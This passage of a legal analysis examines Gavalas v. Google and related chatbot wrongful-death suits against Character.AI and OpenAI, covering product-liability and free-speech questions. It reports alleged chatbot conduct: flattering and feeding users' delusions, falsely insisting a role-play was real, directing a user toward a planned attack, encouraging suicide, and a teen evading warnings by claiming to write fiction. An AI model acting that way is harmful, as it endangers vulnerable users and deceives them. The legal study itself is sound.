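The comparison with fiction particularly helps Google's case. Secret agents, a captive machine that claims to be alive and a lover waiting in another world are standard material for a novel. According to Enterprise AI World, Edelson himself said of the world Gemini created for Jonathan, "It's out of a sci-fi movie." Gemini might have written much the same text for a novelist who asked for these scenes, and few people would want it to refuse. But a novelist would be unlikely to send a photograph of a real licence plate to find out who was following him, or a video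 of himself in tears. The family can argue that Gemini had plenty of evidence that this user was no longer writing a story.

The "general assistant" label could also help Google on several other legal questions. When jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits, a tool with many uses has more benefits to count. Google can also argue that a fatal romance was harder to foresee with an assistant that people use for shopping than with an app sold as a girlfriend. A company that advertises companionship invites people to depend on it emotionally, which may be a reason to expect more care from it. Google can say it made no such offer, unless the phrase "true AI companionship" in the complaint turns out to come from its own marketing.

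This argument can help Google only so much. A company that offers help with almost anything should expect some of its users to be lonely or ill, and Google plainly did, since it says it built safeguards for people in distress.

### Defences missing from the public reports

Neither MLex nor Mealey's mentions Section 230 or proximate cause in its summaries of Google's motion, but those summaries are only a sentence or two long, so Google may well have raised both in its briefs. If it didn't, it may still be able to. Under the federal rules, a defendant that leaves an argument about the legal adequacy of a claim out of its first motion can usually raise it later.

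Google might have a good reason not to press a Section 230 defense, because it describes Gemini's refusals as its own editorial judgments. The more it claims to shape what Gemini will and won't write, the harder it is to argue that the words came from someone else. Google could still argue that Jonathan supplied the story and Gemini only continued it, and the role-play description would help that argument.

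Google may find proximate cause easier to contest after discovery, when it could show a jury the complete logs, including every hotline referral and any replies Jonathan wrote.

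## How the suit differs from those against Character.AI and OpenAI

Joel Gavalas makes much the same legal claims as the families who sued Character Technologies and OpenAI before him. The cases differ more in who used the chatbot, what it allegedly did to them, and whether the defendant built and ran it.

| Suit | User | Chatbot | Defendants | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
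| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (October 2024) | Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI, an app for talking to characters | Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Alphabet | Agreement in principle to settle, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (August 2025) | Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant | OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, unnamed employees and investors | Pending in San Francisco's coordinated proceeding |
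| Seven ChatGPT suits (November 2025) | Seven people aged 17 to 48, four of whom died | ChatGPT | OpenAI companies and Altman | Pending in the same proceeding |
| Two suits over the Suzanne Adams killing (December 2025) | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, who killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT | OpenAI companies and Altman; Microsoft in the state suit | One pending in the same proceeding, one in federal court |
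| Florida State University suits (2026) | The man accused of a mass shooting | ChatGPT | OpenAI and affiliates | OpenAI has moved to dismiss; no reported ruling |
| *Gavalas v. Google* (March 2026) | Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Gemini, a general-purpose assistant | Google and Alphabet | Google has moved to dismiss; no reported ruling |

### Google as the backer of another company's chatbot

Sewell Setzer spent months talking to characters on Character.AI before he died in February 2024. He became most attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and increasingly withdrew from other people. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the character asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love" after he brought up suicide in their final conversations.

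Joel Gavalas also describes a chatbot that played a lover and presented death as a way to be together. But Sewell was a child using an app built for talking to characters, whereas Jonathan was an adult who, by his family's account, never asked Gemini to play a character. Garcia could argue that nobody should expect a 14-year-old to keep fiction separate from reality. Joel Gavalas can't argue that about a 36-year-old, so he has to show that Gemini weakened his son's sense of what was real. He may have a better argument than Garcia about what consumers expect, because a romance is more surprising in a tool for writing and shopping than on Character.AI.

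Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and violation of Florida's consumer-protection statute, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). If California law governs the Gavalas case, the rulings in Garcia's case will be useful examples but won't settle what California law requires.

Garcia also had to explain why Google was a defendant. Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired them in a deal that also gave it a licence to Character's technology. Garcia sued both men along with the companies, and argued that Google had helped build the app and keep it running.

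Google asked the judge to drop it from Garcia's suit. The judge refused because Garcia's allegations were enough to suggest that Google had played a role in the chatbot's development and benefited from its user data, according to a summary in Briefly's *Did Google lie about building a deadly chatbot?* The claims against the two founders also survived, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that supported the suit. Garcia could now look for evidence of Google's role, but the judge had not found that her allegations were true.

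Garcia never had to prove it, because the case settled. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing her, still listed the case as active on 18 February 2026, perhaps only because the parties had not finished the paperwork. Because of the settlement, an appeals court is also unlikely to review the judge's early decisions, which let Garcia treat the app as a product and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech.

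### The suits over ChatGPT

*Raine v. OpenAI* involves a product much more like Gemini. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by November he was confiding in it about suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that it advised him on methods and offered to help with a suicide note, according to the law-journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

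The Raines say that ChatGPT gave encouragement and practical help to their son Adam, who already felt suicidal. Their case doesn't depend on a delusion, whereas the Gavalas family says that Gemini first gave Jonathan a false picture of the world in which dying made sense. A filter that blocked dangerous information might have protected Adam, but it would have found little to block in Jonathan's early chats about a marriage and a conspiracy.

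OpenAI's response to the Raines is a good guide to how Google may defend itself if its motion fails. In November 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had been suicidal for years before he used it. It also said he got around the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". Google likewise points to crisis referrals and, reportedly, to role play. But while OpenAI says Adam used fiction to get around ChatGPT's warnings, Jonathan allegedly asked Gemini whether the story was fiction and it told him it wasn't.

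The Raines also say that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing, so the 38 flags on Jonathan's account are not a new kind of allegation. They allege that before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide, a claim with no obvious counterpart in the Gavalas suit. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that such a safeguard was impossible. Joel Gavalas could also cite the safeguard as evidence that another company had built the kind of shutdown he says Gemini needed, but he would still have to show that it could have worked for delusions.

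Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025, and Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* raised the possibility of a mass tort, in which courts manage many similar injury claims together. The lawyers' petition to combine the cases is attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). It lists four suits over the deaths of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joe Ceccanti (48) and Joshua Enneking, whose age it gives as both 26 and 32. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks are suing over their own injuries. Lacey was the only minor among the seven people the suits concern.

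Two of these deaths closely resemble what Joel Gavalas alleges. Ceccanti went to hospital with a psychotic episode that his family blames on ChatGPT, then stopped therapy and started using ChatGPT again. Enneking allegedly learned from the chatbot that only "imminent plans with specifics" would reach the authorities, but when he gave it specifics, no one came. In both cases, as in Jonathan's, the family says the company had some sign of serious trouble well before the death.

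The design theory is also familiar. In the petition, the lawyers say users became psychologically dependent because of human-like mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, round-the-clock availability and a persistent memory that stored intimate details. Joel Gavalas makes most of the same complaints about Gemini. The lawyers even attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to Adam Raine, although his parents' account doesn't depend on it. That phrase is weak evidence that the cases are alike, because the lawyers wanted one judge to hear them together and had good reason to describe them in the same terms.

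In the four suits over deaths, the lawyers also claim negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff establish a presumption of carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. They cite the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Press accounts of the Gavalas complaint don't mention this claim, although the family also alleges encouragement. The claim would not be easy to prove, because a company whose employees may never have read the messages can say that it didn't deliberately encourage anything.

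### One judge for the OpenAI cases

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that a single judge should handle twelve ChatGPT suits from around California, including the Raines' and the seven filed in November. OpenAI supported the plan, according to the Superior Court of California. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate. Edelson PC, the Gavalas family's law firm, represents both. The order put every case on hold until the new judge took over, including the Raines', which was filed more than two months before the November suits.

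The proceeding has since grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 1 December 2026). In that proceeding, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. No verdict has been reported in any of the suits, and no trial date seems to have been announced.

The alleged harms have become more varied in the newer cases. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, says ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. Interactions with it "made him to believe that with such a character, you are going to suffer", he said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit in October with two others over mental health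 harms. Although Mathias's case involves neither a romance nor a government conspiracy, his father's lawyers still blame a design that put emotional closeness ahead of safety.

*Gavalas* isn't part of the proceeding, which covers only state-court suits against OpenAI. It is in federal court, where the judge scheduled a first case management conference for 2 June 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. But the OpenAI cases could still affect it. A federal judge who applies California law usually follows the state's appeals courts unless there is good reason to think the state supreme court would disagree. Murphy's order sends any appeals to the First Appellate District in San Francisco. If that court decides whether ChatGPT is a product, its ruling could strongly influence how the same question is decided for Gemini. A ruling by Schulman alone would have much less influence.

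State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include suicide, violence and encouragement of delusions. The nine cases, none of which is against Google, are in nine different state courts, so OpenAI can't expect one consistent answer any time soon.

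### When a user's delusion endangers someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former marketing executive, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. He came to believe she was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby", agreed with many of his suspicions. When he asked it to check a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it connected symbols on the receipt to his mother and a demon. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself.

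Much of this resembles what Joel Gavalas alleges. Soelberg expected to be reunited with "Bobby" in the afterlife, and Jonathan allegedly came to see death as a way to join his "wife". Each man also asked a chatbot to check something ordinary, the receipt in Soelberg's case and a photograph of a licence plate in Jonathan's, and the reply seemed to prove his suspicion.

Both estates sued OpenAI. First County Bank's suit for Adams is one of the coordinated cases in San Francisco. It also names Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, putting it in roughly the position Google had in Garcia's case. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which is also hearing *Gavalas*. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes her allegation that he "was more than ready to believe"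 in the delusional world that ChatGPT expanded.

The Lyons suit is probably the closest match to *Gavalas*. In each, the estate of an adult blames a general-purpose assistant for feeding a delusion that ended in his suicide. The claims are nearly identical, but the men's histories differ greatly. Police reports going back to 2018 describe Soelberg's problems with alcohol and his suicide threats and attempts, whereas Jay Edelson says Jonathan had no history of mental illness. OpenAI therefore has more evidence than Google does if it argues that the death would have happened anyway.

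OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the Lyons suit or pause it while the state case went ahead. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 15 April 2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. He reasoned that the chatbot's design might have caused Soelberg's suicide but not his attack on Adams, or the reverse, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other.

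Seeborg was deciding only whether to wait for the state court, not whether OpenAI was liable, but his distinction could weaken Joel Gavalas's case. The most alarming part of the family's account is the trip to the storage centre near Miami's airport, where Jonathan allegedly put other people in danger. Google could accept, for the sake of argument, that it should have noticed a risk of violence and still deny that it had reason to expect a suicide. The family would have to show that both risks came from the same delusion, or that Google had separate warning signs of self-harm. Messages about both violence and self-harm reportedly triggered the 38 flags, so it matters which of them concerned self-harm.

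A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 also says that ChatGPT fuelled a man's delusions and put her in danger. The man is her ex-boyfriend, who she says used it to harass her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She got the order quickly because she was alive, said she faced an immediate threat and asked for something simple. The Gavalas family is asking for something much broader, a redesign of Gemini for everyone.

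### Help with a crime

A gunman killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

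OpenAI answered one of the suits by arguing that it couldn't have known about the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has asked the court to dismiss three suits in all. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

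Google would have trouble using the argument about facts. Someone who wants to commit a crime can misuse a true answer about almost anything, and might have found the same answer in a library book. But Gemini allegedly told Jonathan falsehoods, including claims about a truck and a robot that didn't exist, and told him to act on them. Google would do better to argue that people can't sue over fiction any more than over fact, which is close to what it already argues about "words and ideas".

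The Florida plaintiffs have an advantage over the Gavalas family on the question of fault. The people shot at the university weren't using ChatGPT, and no jury will find them partly responsible for the shooting. Jonathan was the user, so Google can argue that he was partly at fault. But the Florida families have to hold OpenAI responsible for a gunman's crime, while Joel Gavalas has to deal with his son's own decision and not a third party's.

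### What changes when Google runs the chatbot

Joel Gavalas can concentrate on how Google trained Gemini, what it tested and what it did about Jonathan's account. Unlike Garcia, he doesn't need evidence about investments, licences or who employed which engineers.

This also makes it easier to examine what Google knew. Character Technologies ran the app that Sewell used. Even if Garcia had proved that Google helped to build it, she would still have needed evidence that Google knew, or should have known, how dangerous it was. With Gemini, Google designed the model, stored the conversations, attached the flags and decided how to respond to them. The family already has many of Jonathan's chats, but only Google's records can show what the flags triggered and whether the company had considered stronger safeguards.

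Because Gemini is its own product, Google also has a defense it lacked in Garcia's case, where it could point only to its distance from the Character.AI app. Here it can describe the safeguards it designed and say that they worked.

This is the first wrongful-death suit against Google as both the builder and operator of a chatbot, but OpenAI is already in that position in the ChatGPT suits. The absence of individual defendants is more unusual. Garcia sued Character's founders and the Raines sued Altman, but Joel Gavalas has sued only Google and Alphabet, leaving out Sundar Pichai even though Gemini allegedly named Pichai as a target. Suing only the companies spares the family a dispute over what one executive personally decided, but it may also make the case harder to present at trial. Lawyers in the ChatGPT cases can point to Altman's alleged decision to rush out an unsafe model, while nobody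 has yet identified a comparable decision at Google.

Garcia's suit could still help the Gavalas family show that Google had been warned. By the time Jonathan began using Gemini in August 2025, Google had spent almost ten months as a defendant in a case about a chatbot romance that ended in suicide. The Raines sued OpenAI over a general-purpose assistant on 26 August, about five weeks before Jonathan died. A lawsuit can show that a company had heard about a danger, even though it doesn't prove that the allegations are true. Google could reply that Garcia's case was about a child and a role-play app, and that five weeks was very little time to respond to the Raines' suit.

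### How much of *Gavalas* is new

Most elements of this case had appeared before, though Edelson says the "missions" set it apart. The November 2025 suits include some about adults who allegedly became delusional, and the Adams killing shows that people with such delusions can become violent toward others.

People had also seen chatbots as sentient companions before. In April 2025, Florida police shot dead a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who believed that OpenAI had killed "Juliet", a conscious being he thought he had met through ChatGPT. The journey to a real place also has a partial precedent. A 76-year-old man died in March 2025 after a fall in New Jersey on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address in New York.

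The new element seems to be how much of the plan allegedly came from the chatbot. Soelberg already feared his mother, and ChatGPT allegedly strengthened that fear. The widow in Florida says ChatGPT helped a man who was planning an attack. But the Gavalas family says Gemini supplied the enemy, the target and the instructions, and that Jonathan had no reason to go to the storage centre before it sent him there. If the full logs confirm this, Google can't easily describe Gemini as a tool that a dangerous person misused. If they show that Jonathan invented large parts of the story, the case will look much more like Soelberg's.

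Edelson PC says this is the first suit to allege that a chatbot helped with a mass-casualty attack. The dates are consistent with that, since Chabba's widow sued two months later. But the claim is only about the order of the lawsuits, as the Florida State University shooting, in which people died, took place almost a year before Joel Gavalas sued. Nobody was hurt at the storage centre, so the planned attack is evidence of how dangerous Gemini allegedly was, but the family can't collect damages for the plan itself.

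The suits also differ on voice. Gemini Live, Google's voice feature, is central to the Gavalas family's account, but the November plaintiffs' lawyers did not include voice among the ChatGPT features they blamed in their petition. If the full logs show that Gavalas's attachment grew mainly through spoken conversation, the court may have to consider voice as a design choice.

The suit also tests whether the problem goes beyond one model. The Raines and the seven November plaintiffs all blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Joel Gavalas says that a different company's model, with different training, did much the same thing to his son. If he proves it, it will be hard to believe that the danger came from GPT-4o being unusually flattering and ended with that model.

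Joel Gavalas will have to gather most of his own evidence, because documents about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o are not direct evidence about Gemini. Lawyers in the OpenAI cases can also compare dozens of users and look for a pattern, which would help show that the fault lies in the design and not in one unusual conversation. Gavalas has only one comparable Gemini case to draw on, *Emma v. Google*, which the EdTech Law Center helped bring in November.

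## Whether a chatbot counts as a product

A company can be strictly liable for a defective design, meaning liable even if it wasn't careless, but generally only if it supplied a product. Strict liability doesn't cover services or ideas. A cook whose pressure cooker explodes may not have to show that anyone was at fault, but a reader who loses money on a newspaper's investment tip does. Google argues that Gemini's output falls outside strict liability, as the newspaper's tip does, while Joel Gavalas argues that Gemini is a product, like the pressure cooker.

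### What the label changes

Under strict liability, the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct. If the judge decides that Gemini isn't a product, the family will lose any strict-liability claims for design defect and failure to warn. They will also be unable to use the California rule that can make a manufacturer justify its design. They would then have to prove negligence, which means showing that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently from Google.

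The negligence claim could survive such a ruling. For example, the allegation that Google did nothing about the 38 flags concerns how it managed an account, and the family could make much the same complaint about a telephone service.

Classifying Gemini as a product could also lead to harsher consequences for Google. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026) notes that some people would call product liability law "highly punitive". Juries have awarded punitive damages against companies that failed to warn of a known danger or to properly study a known risk. Rinkerman also mentions the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that coordinates recalls. But a ruling for the Gavalas family wouldn't by itself put Gemini under that agency's authority, because the agency uses its own statutory definition of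 a consumer product.

### Ideas in a book

Google's most useful precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to extend product liability "to embrace the ideas and expression in a book".

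The judges accepted that a book is a physical object, but the injury had come from the information in it. They worried that liability without fault would make people afraid to share ideas and theories. The negligence claim failed too, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. So if the family loses the product claims, the negligence claim could still fail as well.

*Winter* also has a passage that could help the family. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide in *Winter* was more like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

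If Gemini encouraged violence and self-harm, it failed to produce the result Google says it intended. The family's lawyers can't easily use that argument as it stands, because they say Gemini's behaviour "was not a malfunction". The judges who made the remark about software also didn't need it to decide their case.

Later judges have applied the same rule to software. Rinkerman describes *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), in which a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal judge in Connecticut held that the game wasn't a product for the purposes of her claim, because the harm came from its expressive ideas. Video games also respond to their users, so the family probably can't avoid *Winter* just by pointing out that Gemini is interactive.

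### The design of an app

Google was a defendant in both of the leading decisions on the other side. One came from litigation over social-media addiction in the Northern District of California, the federal district also hearing *Gavalas*. Young people, parents, school districts and state attorneys general filed hundreds of suits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube, alleging that the companies designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use. The companies argued that their platforms were services, so product liability couldn't apply.

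In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected an "all or nothing" approach to whether platforms are products. In her *Order granting and denying in part*, she considered whether each alleged defect resembled something in a physical product or amounted to a complaint about ideas and content. Parental controls easily met the test for a product, because medicine bottles and televisions also have locks to protect children. She blocked claims over several other features, including endless feeds, on separate federal grounds.

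Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, conclude that plaintiffs can argue that a particular feature works like the safety mechanisms or controls courts already judge in physical goods, and no longer need to prove that software in general is a product. This helps the Gavalas family, because a judge could treat a missing shut-off as a product defect without deciding that a conversation is a product. The lawyers add that even a company that eventually wins may have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments long before then.

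The other decision is Judge Anne Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 in Megan Garcia's suit. Character Technologies had argued that its chatbots were software, not tangible goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway accepted that courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products, and cited the *Mortal Kombat* case. But she also cited a Florida state court that had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver.

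Conway reasoned that Sewell Setzer's conversations may have harmed him but "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). She therefore treated Character.AI as a product, but only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

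Any harmful sentence from a chatbot is possible only because of how someone designed the chatbot, so reading "only possible" literally could let the exception override the rule about ideas. Garcia could distinguish the exception from the rule by pointing to features less directly tied to the chatbot's words, such as the app's lack of age checks, which Law360 lists among her arguments. Joel Gavalas can't complain about age checks, since his son was 36. Most of the defects he alleges are much more closely tied to the conversation itself.

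Conway's ruling doesn't bind the court in San Jose, though it would carry more weight there if Florida law governed the claims. In July 2025 she refused to certify an early appeal, and the case settled before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

### Bogard v. TikTok

A decision by Virginia DeMarchi, the magistrate judge first assigned to *Gavalas*, is less encouraging for the family. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, a group of parents and a foundation said YouTube and TikTok had left up most of the videos they reported for showing choking challenges and other dangerous content. They sued, calling the reporting systems defective products. The companies answered that reviewing reports is "a quintessential service", according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google, TikTok In Battle Over Potentially Harmful Video*.

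DeMarchi dismissed the suit in February 2025 but let the plaintiffs try again. The law firm Dechert understood her to mean that the plaintiffs hadn't clearly identified the product or the defect. In their new complaint, they therefore named an "automated reporting tool" as the product and said it was defective because it couldn't check videos against the platforms' own rules. As evidence, they said the tool had found violations in fewer than 5% of the videos they reported, and that human reviewers had reached different decisions after the press contacted YouTube.

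She dismissed the claims again after a hearing in July 2025. In her *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she assumed that California law applied and found that the plaintiffs had reworded their complaint without changing its substance. They still called the tool defective because it hadn't reached the decisions they wanted. She wrote that the alleged defect was not "content-agnostic" and quoted *Winter*. She also thought that the plaintiffs' distress came from watching the videos and seeing them stay up, not from a flaw in the tool.

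Google can quote much of this against the Gavalas family, who on Google's account also describe a dispute about content in the language of design. But DeMarchi left open whether software can be a product. She had accepted that a reporting tool might be defective "in certain circumstances", and she dismissed the second complaint without deciding whether these tools were products. The plaintiffs had also alleged that the tools were difficult to use, and a product claim based on that might have gone further than the claim they brought, which was about wrong decisions.

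*Gavalas* also differs in ways that help the family. Strict liability in California requires physical harm to a person or property. DeMarchi had to assume that severe distress might be enough, whereas Jonathan died. She rejected the negligence claim partly because people generally have no duty to rescue others from a danger they didn't create. Joel Gavalas says Google created the danger to Jonathan.

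### When the company's software writes the words

On YouTube, users make the videos and Google makes the system that recommends them, so a judge can begin to separate content from design by asking who made what. This doesn't work for Gemini, because Google's model generates the replies. Engineers train a model to be warmer or more cautious by changing which words it is likely to produce.

Google can argue that any complaint about Gemini's training is therefore a complaint about Gemini's words. The family can respond that Google is far more responsible for those words than Putnam was for the mushroom book, which Putnam neither wrote nor edited.

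If Gemini told someone that a poisonous mushroom was safe to eat, Google would say that the law should treat the answer like the same sentence in a printed guide. But unlike an author's mistake, which stays in one book, Gemini's might come from a general fault in a model that Google can test and retrain. Gemini would then resemble a batch of compasses that all point slightly the wrong way. The comparison is strongest if the family can show that Gemini tends to make the same kind of mistake with other users.

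In their June opposition to Google's motion, the family's lawyers describe Gemini as a dangerous product that happens to imitate human language. They blame Google's "deliberate design choices" for the danger, according to MLex. Their claim that Gemini's outputs aren't speech mainly addresses the First Amendment, but it also bears on *Winter*. The Ninth Circuit worried about silencing people who have something to say, and that concern is weaker if no person composed the message. But Jonathan read or heard the replies as ideas, and a jury would still have to judge their effect on him.

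### Three features, described without Gemini's words

DeMarchi's term "content-agnostic" suggests a test for the family's theory. The family is more likely to persuade a judge that the complaint is about design if they can explain what is wrong with a feature without mentioning anything Gemini said.

Staying in character is the hardest feature to describe this way. The lawyers could say that Gemini had no mechanism for dropping a persona when a user was in trouble. But a persona consists of what a chatbot says, and nobody would object to a chatbot staying in a harmless one.

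The family could respond that a childproof cap also matters only because of what is in the bottle. This is partly persuasive, since a judge may need to know the contents to understand the danger even if the defect is in the cap. But the comparison is imperfect because making a chatbot drop its character changes what it says, whereas adding a cap doesn't change the medicine. A judge who followed *Bogard* closely would probably treat an objection to the chatbot staying in character as a complaint about content.

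Memory is much easier to describe. The lawyers can say that Google automatically carried details from one conversation into later ones without first asking the user, and that description is the same whether the user talks about recipes or secret agents. Explaining the harm is harder. Particle's *Father Sues Google, Alleging Gemini Drove His Son to Suicide* summarises the complaint as blaming voice and memory together for a "delusional bond". Stored facts alone wouldn't have created that bond, and Google can say that the harm came from how Gemini used them in its replies. Conway's reasoning would still leave room for the claim, because the memory feature made those replies possible, but DeMarchi's reasoning about the source of the harm might not.

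The family's best candidate for a product defect is the missing automatic shut-off. They can argue that Gemini had nothing to pause or end a session as warning signs built up, like a heater with no cut-out. Fortune quotes the complaint as alleging that "no escalation controls were activated". This argument need not rely on Gemini's replies, since the family could point to warning signs such as Jonathan's own messages, the photographs of weapons he uploaded and the hours he spent talking.

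Google's account of the crisis referrals could weaken this claim. If Gemini detected signs of distress and responded with a hotline number, it did have a safety mechanism, and the family would be arguing that the mechanism gave the wrong response. That argument is uncomfortably close to the one the *Bogard* plaintiffs made about the reporting tools. A simple time limit would avoid this problem because it applies regardless of content. But the family would have to show that a forced break would have helped Jonathan, who could have returned to the same story the next morning.

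### The lack of a ruling in 2026

No court seems to have ruled in 2026 on whether ChatGPT, Gemini or any other chatbot is a product. The Superior Court of California calls its coordinated proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name reflects what the plaintiffs allege. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that coordination doesn't address the merits. Judging by the Daily Journal's report, the judge in the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide didn't address the question either when he refused in April to pause the case.

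OpenAI disputes the "product" label wherever it can, including in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. According to Rinkerman, a victim's widow argues in that litigation that OpenAI itself has described ChatGPT as a product. This may help her with a jury, but it is weak legal evidence, because banks also call mortgages products and nobody can bring a product liability claim over a mortgage.

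### What an ordinary user expects

If the product claims reach trial, the jury will have to decide whether Gemini's design was defective. Under the first test in *Barker*, the family would need to show that Gemini was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Adam Raine's parents make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

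The test seems to suit the Gavalas case. Someone who opens a general-purpose assistant for help with shopping doesn't expect it to declare its love or send him armed to a storage centre. People also expect a straight answer when they sincerely ask whether a conversation is role play, though much would depend on what was said earlier in the conversation.

Google could also argue that people know chatbots make mistakes. But someone who expects an occasional wrong date doesn't therefore expect encouragement to die.

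The bigger obstacle may be a later California decision, *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). The state's supreme court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design. Drivers know a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight, but they may have no useful expectations about how its parts should behave in a complicated crash.

The family will want to compare Gemini's alleged encouragement of suicide to the exploding car. Google will probably say that the interaction of training, memory and a user's state of mind over two months is more like the crash, and that jurors need experts to understand it. If the judge agrees with Google, the family will have to rely on *Barker*'s risk-benefit test. The result could differ under Florida law, because the state's supreme court strongly favoured the consumer-expectation test in *Aubin v. Union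 Carbide* (2015).

### Risks and benefits

Jurors weighing a design's risks against its benefits can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and what users would have lost by it.

*Barker* concerns the benefits of the challenged design, not everything the product can do, so Gemini's usefulness for everyday tasks such as writing cover letters may help Google less than it first appears. Google would need to justify any challenged design choice, such as leaving memory on by default or letting a session continue after repeated warning signs.

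The balance could differ greatly between features. Staying in character is clearly valuable in fiction, while memory would be almost as convenient if users had to switch it on. On the likelihood of harm, Google can say that deaths like Jonathan's are extremely rare. The family can answer that a company that offers a chatbot to the general public should expect even rare reactions to happen to somebody.

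Google may have supplied some evidence that a safer design was feasible. Its public response to the suit linked to an evaluation of how AI models handle self-harm scenarios, in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass all the critical tests, according to Fortune. Jonathan had used the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google released Gemini 3 the month after he died. The family could argue that if Google could build a safer model by then, it could have done more before August. But a model may do well when a user talks plainly about self-harm and still miss the danger in a love story where dying is called a "transference". The family would need tests much closer to Jonathan's conversations to show that a safer design would have protected him.

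## Whether free-speech or platform law protects a chatbot's answers

Google's free-speech defence depends on whether Gemini's output is speech, whose rights a damages award would restrict, and whether a company can be liable for speech that contributes to a suicide. Even if Google shows that the output is speech and users have a right to receive it, the family could still win, because people can sue over some kinds of speech, such as libel and fraud. Section 230 is a separate defence that depends on who created the words.

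### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

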